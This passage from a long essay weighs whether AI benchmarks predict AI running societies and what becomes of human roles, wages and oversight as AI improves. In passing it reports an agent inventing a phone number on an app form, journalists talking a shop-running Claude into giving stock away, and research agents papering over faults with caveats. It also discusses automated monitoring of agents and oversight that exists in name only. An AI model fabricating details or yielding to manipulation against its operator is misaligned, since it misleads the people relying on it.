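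These are one group's estimates, and Redwood Research says the 90% figure depends heavily on which tasks one picks. If they are roughly right, the likely explanation is that AI fails at some tasks and succeeds at others regardless of length. A long 50% horizon would then be a poor guide to which tasks people could safely leave to AI.

### When errors can be caught

The chance of finishing 1,000 steps is 37% if nobody catches any errors. It rises to 61% if a checker catches half of them in time for the AI to correct them, and to 99% if the checker catches 99 in 100, even though the AI makes errors just as often.

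Redwood Research describes how this works in software. The AI first writes tests, then runs them, fixes whatever fails and runs them again, perhaps for days. A bad early decision rarely matters much because a later test will expose it. In two trials, AI completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work, though the code was of low quality and the AI sometimes needed reminding to keep going. In principle, a system that always noticed its mistakes and recovered from them could keep working forever, so its time horizon would be infinite.

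The AI can only do this if it has an easy check that it can trust. Redwood Research finds that performance drops sharply on tasks that a company can grade during training but the AI cannot easily check for itself while working. Performance is somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Checking is also only half of error correction, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the central questions of two research papers to AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then marked the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

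The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. The researchers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and those systems identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never changed direction after that, and spent less than half their budget for model use.

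Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were marking an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's model and saw nearly all the same failures. In the calculation above, a checker that catches 99 errors in 100 does not help if the system cannot work out what to do instead.

### Work that somebody paid for

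Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to ordinary employment. It uses 240 of the 550 projects collected from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

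At launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. Nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too soon. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, for Anthropic's models, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, the highest rate in the published table. The Decoder had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that testers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model.

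A sixfold rise in less than a year is impressive, although some of it may be due to better equipment. The newer models could use more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised their drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 in the original tests. The best AI still failed about five projects in six.

AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons for the index. AI could not transcribe a piece of music, which may not take a professional long, but it finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours. If the same is true of government, an AI that could do a year's work in one department might be unable to do an afternoon's work in another.

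The index also provides some evidence on whether AI could do the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times what human reviewers gave it. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To spot this, a judge would have had to open the 3D file, and current AI is bad at operating that kind of software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but a client could not rely on it to decide whether to pay for a project.

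In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests for Epoch AI, a research institute. They expect scores to rise along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too neatly defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The index also leaves out most of what a minister does, because it excludes any project that requires physical labour, conversation with the client or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded.

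Epoch has also tested AI on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some of his tasks, and AI failed all of them. That October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger set of the institute's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They earned marks for meeting parts of a marking scheme, so this doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks. A report plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a person to redo it. None of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

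### Keeping a shop

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test that gives an AI one long, messy task, usually in a real setting. The testers can step in if something incidental blocks the AI, such as a CAPTCHA, and afterwards they study the record of what it did. These tests reveal much more than a score does about how an AI works and where it goes wrong. But they are hard to repeat, and a single run is not enough to rank one model above another.

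Project Vend is the best-known example, and the closest thing so far to putting an AI in charge of an institution, though a very small one. From June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run an automated shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, false beliefs about its situation and overly generous discounts.

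A second phase used newer models and more than one location, and Anthropic reported a profit every week. But Anthropic had also invited journalists at the Wall Street Journal to look for weaknesses, and they talked Claudius into giving everything away. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence still listed managing a profitable vending machine among the things Claude Opus 4.5 could not do. Whether that was fair depends on whether a shop must be able to resist such manipulation to count as profitable.

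Andon Labs then began a third phase, in which an agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease. Luna was to choose the products, design the brand and hire human staff. This is a much better test than the first two, because some of Luna's mistakes, such as hiring the wrong person or ordering stock that nobody wants, will take months to show up in the accounts.

In their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store, which involved writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and waiting for Apple's reviewers. Writing and submitting the app took 45 minutes and cost about $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent spent most of the remaining $975 or so checking every few minutes for the approval.

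The agent needed one avoidable intervention because it could not find login details that the team had already given it. It also made up a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for the real one, and Apple approved the app anyway. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that Apple should prepare for thousands of automated submissions, and they warned the company a month before publishing. A false phone number on an app form does little harm, but an official who invented missing details in benefit claims would do a great deal, especially if the claims were approved, as the app was.

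Companies run open-world evaluations too, and those are harder to trust. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, and that simple operating systems are a common student exercise with many examples online. They still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, but it was poor evidence that agents can create something new.

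### What a society adds

The people who set a benchmark decide beforehand what counts as success. The residents of a town choosing between a bypass and a new hospital ward may not agree on that, since they want different things and some would lose whichever plan was chosen. An AI might predict the effects of both plans better than any official and still be unable to calculate which one the town should choose.

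Feedback on running a society is also slow, and sometimes never comes. A coding agent may run its tests hundreds of times in a day, but the effects of a change to primary schools may not be clear for fifteen years, and by then the economy, the families and the teachers will also have changed. The Remote Labor Index left out even the task of raising a website's search ranking, because testers would have had to wait too long for the result. An AI that learns by trial and error would get few attempts at school reform in a human lifetime.

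Opponents adapt to whatever a government does. A company's accountants study a new tax in order to avoid it, and a hostile state looks for what border guards don't inspect. Most benchmarks, however, stay the same no matter how well a model does. In Project Vend, the same shop that made a weekly profit from ordinary customers failed when a few journalists tried to beat it. The journalists could gain only a good story, but people who learned to fool an AI in charge of a treasury could make billions.

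Some decisions also allow no second attempt. Kapoor and colleagues held two dry runs before the app experiment to find and fix faults, but a government cannot hold a dry run of a war. Stanislav Petrov had only one chance to judge the missile warning of 1983, and if he had been wrong, nobody could have undone the consequences.

People who run societies face all these difficulties too, and often do badly. It would be unfair to demand 99.9% reliability from an AI minister when human ministers come nowhere near it. Societies cope partly because other people catch some of the errors. Courts overturn unlawful decisions, newspapers expose failures and voters remove governments. An AI minister under the same checks might do well enough, even if it made as many mistakes as a human one.

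Gradual disempowerment threatens this arrangement because the people who do the checking would also hand their work to AI. If the AI that wrote the policies and the AI that reviewed them had the same blind spots, as the automated judge and the automated freelancers did, the checks would catch fewer errors than people would expect from the number of checks.

### What would make the extrapolation sound

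Success in narrow tasks would be good evidence about whether AI could run a society if scores on those tasks had a record of predicting how well AI does unfamiliar, messy work before anyone had tried it on that work. So far the record is mixed. Models with higher scores tend to do better at freelance work, but the two that led Epoch's general index still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees.

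Tests that share the difficulties of government would give more direct evidence. A county could let an AI plan one town's bus services for five years while human planners did the same in a similar town nearby. The residents would have to agree in advance on how to judge the results, or at least on who would judge them. Bus companies and pressure groups would be free to lobby and mislead both the AI and the human planners. Independent researchers would need the full records, including those of any failed trials, which Google did not publish for its operating system. If AI did well in dozens of such trials, in different services and countries, it would be fair to expect it to do well in the next one, even without proof that it was generally intelligent.

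Even then, trials of this kind would reveal little about rare disasters. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a fatal error in fewer than one decision in a thousand, testers would need to see about 3,000 independent decisions without a single failure. They could do this for benefit claims but not for nuclear alerts, because there have been too few real alerts, and simulated ones show only how the AI behaves in simulations. A country that let an AI make decisions about nuclear alerts would have to rely on an understanding of how the AI works, or hope that it would not make a fatal error.

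Sceptics should have to meet the same standard. Someone who argues that AI will never run a ministry because it cannot run a shop today is also extrapolating, by assuming that AI will not improve. A system's failure at a task does not show that its successors will fail too. Freelance work seemed safe when AI could do one project in 40, but less than a year later it could do about one in six.

A sound sceptical argument would have to identify an obstacle and explain why it will last. In 2021 Mitchell proposed common sense as the obstacle, but she described it so broadly that it is hard to say what result would show that AI had acquired it. Poor judgement is a better candidate at present. It accounts for much of what went wrong in the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned, and Redwood Research found it to be the biggest obstacle when it tried to automate its own safety research.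 Redwood also thinks that judgement is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks, which is a reason to expect government to be one of the later jobs that AI learns to do well. But slower progress is no reason to expect that AI will never learn to govern, and Redwood now estimates a little under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about twice its earlier estimate.

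## What became of people in fields where machines overtook them?

If AI became better than people at running a ministry, people would not necessarily lose the job. Chess professionals still earn a living nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion, though nobody now hires a clerk to do long division. Whether people keep a role after a machine surpasses them seems to depend largely on why anyone wanted a person in it.

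### Chess and Go

Professional chess players used to compete and work out which moves were best, for their own preparation and for readers of books and newspapers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have since taken over the analysis so completely that anyone with a phone can correct a grandmaster. People still compete against each other, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. Professionals now prepare with programs but can't use them during games, so tournament organisers search players for hidden devices.

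Professional Go players improved after machines overtook them. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's victories, partly because players were trying moves nobody had played before. Lee, however, retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat.

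For some years, a person working with a program seemed likely to be the strongest chess player. Kasparov played the first serious match of this kind in 1998. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that in a similar tournament in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. His figures don't show how many games each side played, so they are only weak evidence that people still added strength. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the human in a chess team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

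So people stopped adding strength to chess programs at some point between 2005 and 2025, eight to 28 years after Deep Blue's victory, and probably after 2014 if Kelly's figures are a fair guide. A person can evidently remain useful for a while after a machine becomes the better player, but in chess this period ended, and the people who had been good at directing programs no longer had a contest they could win with that skill.

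Being superhuman on average also doesn't rule out terrible mistakes. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any professional. Researchers had trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and Pelrine learned the trick it found. He encircled a group of KataGo's stones so slowly that it failed to detect a danger a human beginner might well have noticed.

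### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. Prospect reports that he has since withdrawn the advice. It gives the example of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016.

Demand for radiologists grew across the United States, not only at one successful hospital group that might have attracted patients and staff from elsewhere. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. With so many vacancies, a student who had ignored Hinton would have had no trouble finding work.

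One reason Mousa gives is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. In a study she cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time on it. They also advised other doctors, talked to patients, supervised scans and taught. Doctors may also order more scans when reading them becomes quicker, so a radiologist who reads each scan faster can still be as busy as before.

AI has nevertheless taken over some of the reading. In Sweden, Hernström and colleagues (2025) assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read those with high scores while one read the rest. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and did 44% fewer readings. For a fixed number of mammograms,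 Sweden would have needed far fewer hours of radiologists' time. The trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists using the software did better than the software would have done by itself.

Radiology is good evidence against confidently predicting the future of a whole profession from one of its tasks. It is weaker evidence of what happens after a machine overtakes people, because AI has not clearly overtaken radiologists at most of their work.

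### Software and AI research

The change has gone furthest at the companies that make AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code and documents when work on its first models began in 2021, then used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code by September 2026, and engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work.

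Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold over roughly the same period. A company growing that fast can automate most of a job and still need more people to do the rest, while an ordinary firm with steady sales might not need them.

In research, which involves deciding what to build as well as building it, people still do more. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's scale, which runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work that AI does with nobody involved. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction. The word is generous, because a person still chooses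 the task and supervises. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, but Anthropic found no area of its research at level 5. These are the company's own estimates, based on records such as internal messages.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. But when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in over half the cases. Planning was a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still decided which results to pursue. The figure of over half may be inexact, because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The interventions are also hard to interpret, since researchers might have stepped in because an agent was failing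 or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside group METR had a small team spend 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous rate, and that most of the speed-up was due to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence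 that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the redactions were meant to avoid showing rivals how to go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with the company's pace only doubling. They may have overestimated, or work may be piling up as it waits for people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* suggests the latter, reporting that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a later Anthropic report that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This shows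 both that the agents still need people and how much a company could gain by removing that wait.

People who haven't started their careers may be most at risk. According to Business Today, junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of all technical hires. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers for *Working with AI*, a November 2026 report that HeadTopics summarised in Japanese. Employees had lost their jobs to AI at only two of the firms, but about two-thirds had cut hiring because of it. Ten had hired more.

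Other fields may not follow software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that nearly half of all the actions AI agents took through Anthropic's public interface were in software engineering. Code is unusually easy to test, and programmers were the first to try the tools, so their current situation may be a poor guide to the future of work in a tax office.

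### Does a person improve on the machine?

If people now direct and check AI, it matters whether the result is better than what AI would produce alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To make the results comparable, they converted them to Hedges' g, an effect size that expresses differences in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

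People working with AI usually did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, working together raised the better performance by 0.46, and where the AI was better, it lowered it by 0.54. Combinations also did worse on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, than on creating something, such as a text or an image. Hardly any of these experiments used systems like today's, so the results describe work with older AI.

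Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors seem to have ignored much of the model's good advice, though the trial was small, used written cases rather than real patients, and didn't train the doctors to use the model.

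A person who is less accurate than a machine can improve its results only if she knows when to distrust it, and otherwise she can make them worse. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time, with independent errors. The program is right and the person wrong on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. If the person overruled the program every time they disagreed, she would be wrong in about five of every six disagreements, and the pair would score 80%. If she could tell which 4% to overrule, they would score 99%.

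### Skills that fade

Knowing when to distrust a machine takes skill, and people may lose that skill by relying on the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

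The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. A fall of six percentage points within months is still worrying, because a clinic would need its doctors to perform well without the software if it failed.

Younger workers might never acquire the skill. A law firm in Anthropic's interviews found that its junior lawyers learned less once AI wrote the first drafts, so it had junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together. This takes up senior lawyers' time, so a firm under pressure to cut costs might not do it.

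Losing a skill doesn't always leave people worse off. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They worry about people losing the ability to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values and act on that judgement. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person fails to do these things. This is much more personal than losing influence over how the world is run, so even a president could be disempowered in this sense.

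In one study, an automated tool rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to disempower users. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher when people asked about relationships and lifestyle. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted what they had sent and said it had not been them.

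Potential for harm is easier to detect than harm itself, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which suggests that training an AI to please people might make the problem worse. The researchers also found that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether Claude, the users, or the people who chose to leave feedback had changed.

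Sharma and colleagues connect this to gradual disempowerment. They expect people to lose work first to other people who use AI, and only later to AI on its own. If the people who use AI let it make their judgements for them, humans could end up making few of a company's decisions even while it still employs many people.

### Directing and checking

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend a growing share of their work controlling it and specifying what it should do. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual labour, but machines took over much of that labour, and factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to equipment breakdowns.

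Narayanan and Kapoor base this prediction on their view that machines beat people so thoroughly at chess because speed matters there, and that it doesn't in most real work. They also think AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with its help. If they are right, a person with good tools could supervise AI indefinitely.

They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and automatic cut-offs like circuit breakers. They think requiring a person to approve every step would usually make automation pointless, so either the person would approve steps without checking them or a competitor with fewer safeguards would win. They expect companies to keep people in control mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, but they also expect regulation to help.

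Software work has so far changed much as predicted. At Anthropic, the share of interactive AI sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, Business Today reports. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, so their knowledge was still useful.

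But AI is also taking over the checking. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at a time on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. Another automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. According to Mint, about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. This is roughly the kind of monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and no company could hire enough people to read everything 30,000 agents do. But it may also mean that very few people are needed to supervise a great deal of work, and that they see only what automated systems pass on to them.

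The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the comparison with industry. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't obvious where they would move if machines replaced brains too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that somebody still has to decide what the machines are for. That seems right, but a small board of directors could decide that for an entire industry.

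Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from profit also weakens as AI improves. A company keeps a human reviewer while she catches costly errors. Once errors become rare, or she overrules the AI wrongly more often than rightly, the company has a financial reason to remove her. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from beginning to end. They expect the added risk to hold companies back, which it might if the company that takes the risk also pays for the accidents.

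### Petrov's doubt

The most famous case of a person rightly overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov's, though it is a military case, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. On the night of 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov dismissed the warning because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the system was new and had faults. Sunlight on clouds had apparently set off the false alarm.

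Petrov was no better than the satellites at seeing missiles, but he knew other things, such as what an American attack would probably look like. He was therefore unlikely to make the same errors as the system. By the arithmetic above, this gave him a reason to think that this was one of the few times to overrule the machine. He later admitted he had not been sure.

A more capable system could also take such knowledge into account, and people with the same authority have made mistakes when the computer's data were correct. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. People remember Petrov because he was right, but judging whether an officer makes a warning system safer would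 also require counting the Vincennes and every case in which somebody wrongly dismissed a real danger.

Petrov's example therefore supports keeping people who can reach their own conclusions more than it supports keeping just anyone on duty. An officer who had spent her career watching an AI give correct warnings, and who had ten seconds to decide and no other source of information, would oversee it in name only.

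### Adding skill or being wanted

Software engineers keep their role because they still improve the software. Few users care whether a person wrote an app, so if AI wrote better software without help, customers would give companies no reason to keep the engineers. Chess professionals can't improve on a chess program's moves, but they keep their role because spectators want to watch people struggle, and better programs don't threaten that interest. Radiologists are in between. They still add skill, but some patients also want a doctor to tell them that they have cancer, and the law may require a doctor to sign the report.

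Demand for a human can protect a role from better machines, but only if the people who want a human can insist on one. A chess federation can ban computers from its tournaments, and no player can win honestly by breaking the ban. A firm whose customers prefer to speak to a person can keep its staff as long as those customers will pay for them. Courts, parliaments and town councils can set their own rules too, so chess is a better model for them than for companies or armies, which have to keep up with rivals.

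Voting is the clearest political example. Citizens have the vote because the government governs them, not because they are good at predicting the effects of tax policy, which most of them aren't. The government would still govern them if an AI could predict those effects perfectly, so the AI's skill would be no reason to take the vote away. Voters could still end up choosing between politicians who do whatever the AI recommends.

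## Would production still need people?

Voters and chess fans insist on people, but most customers don't care whether a person or a machine packs their groceries or fills in their tax returns. Employers might still pay people to do such work even if machines did it better, because of comparative advantage, a principle economists have understood for two centuries.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour a person can write one report or cook four meals, while a machine with a fixed amount of computing power can write 100 reports or cook 40 meals. The machine is 100 times as fast at writing reports but only ten times as fast at cooking. If the person cooks four meals instead of writing a report, the machine can cook four fewer and use the six minutes saved to write ten reports. Together they then produce nine more reports and the same number of meals. Economists say that the person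 has a comparative advantage in cooking, because in the time it takes to cook a meal, she could write only a quarter of a report, while the machine could write two and a half.

So she still gains from trade, but she may not earn much. Nobody will pay her more for the four meals she cooks in an hour than it would cost to have a machine cook them, which takes a tenth of an hour. If a unit of compute costs $50 an hour, her hour is worth at most $5, and if the price of compute falls to $5, at most 50 cents. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no law of economics ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay above any particular level.

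Someone earning fifty cents an hour would not necessarily go hungry. With compute at $5, machine-made meals could sell for 12.5 cents each, excluding ingredients, so an hour's pay would still buy the four meals she cooks in an hour. But she also needs somewhere to live, and cheap compute does little to create more land. She would become poorer if her pay fell faster than the prices of what she has to buy.

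The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that compute may stay expensive. In his example, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor could produce $200 in that hour. Using the compute to treat a patient would give up $1,000 of value, so the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in that role.

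Some of Smith's readers replied that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. He answered that more AI would make people richer, that they would then want more from AI, and that the cost of diverting it from its best uses would therefore keep rising without limit. That doesn't follow, because supply can grow faster than demand. Demand for computing has risen enormously since the 1970s, yet the price of a calculation has fallen. His better argument is that chip factories are hard to build. The cost of a factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, though each generation of factories has also made far more powerful chips.

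When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that the argument works only if something limits AI without limiting people. Compute does this, since human brains don't use any. But people also need energy and land, and the owners of AI might bid up their prices until others could not afford heating or food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He thinks most governments would step in before people starved, and he favours some legal limit on what data centres can use.

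### Workers and horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a horse is worth keeping. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of freight, and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer who owns both should have the horse plough, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. But if hauling those ten ton-miles earns less than it costs to feed and stable the horse, the farmer is better off without the horse.

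The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between workers and horses famous. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming before tractors replaced them entirely. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about three million in 1960.

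Before that, new technology had usually made more work for horses. A horse could pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, and canals made transport so much cheaper that people moved far more goods. Railways wiped out the coaches that competed with them directly. Liverpool and Manchester had 29 daily coaches running between them in early 1830 and only one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* observes that the usual reassurance to workers, that new industries will always need them, would have sounded just as good a century ago if said about horses.

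The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors were replacing the horses that ate it, but cheaper feed did not save the horses. The LessWrong post's author suggests in a comment that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. The cook would be in a similar position if she could afford her meals but not her rent.

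Leontief knew that the comparison had limits. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote, "Human beings are not horses; they can reason," and added that in a democracy they could also vote. He wanted voters to choose shorter working hours and government support for family incomes. The normal working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but was still 41.8 in 1977. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a New York Times column, quotes his joke that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have voted them the money they needed.

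In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out other differences between people and horses. People can own property, vote and revolt. They also want things that only other people can give them, such as a good coach or a familiar bartender. Horses never spent money, so no horse could keep another in work. Of these differences, only the desire for human company keeps people employed. Property, votes and revolts could at best get them an income without a job.

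Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, estimates how much work that desire could support. He supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy completely and that people spend the other 15% on things like elder care, live music and surgery, where human labour makes up at least 30% of the value. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income.

A 4.5% share is small, but the economy could be much larger. If workers get about two-thirds of income now, output would have to grow roughly 15-fold before 4.5% of it was worth as much as they earn today. This would take about 135 years at 2% growth a year, and about 16 years at 18%. His calculation is therefore reassuring mostly because it assumes very fast growth.

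Albrecht reports that the economist Philip Trammell doubts people would keep spending even 15% on one another. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market, and its share fell below 20% as other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. If AI keeps inventing new pleasures, human services could shrink as a share of spending in the same way. Albrecht replies that as people have grown richer, they have spent more on services that involve people. He also cites experiments in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had. Both findings come from a world where machine alternatives to therapists and nurses are usually worse.

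### Two models of wages

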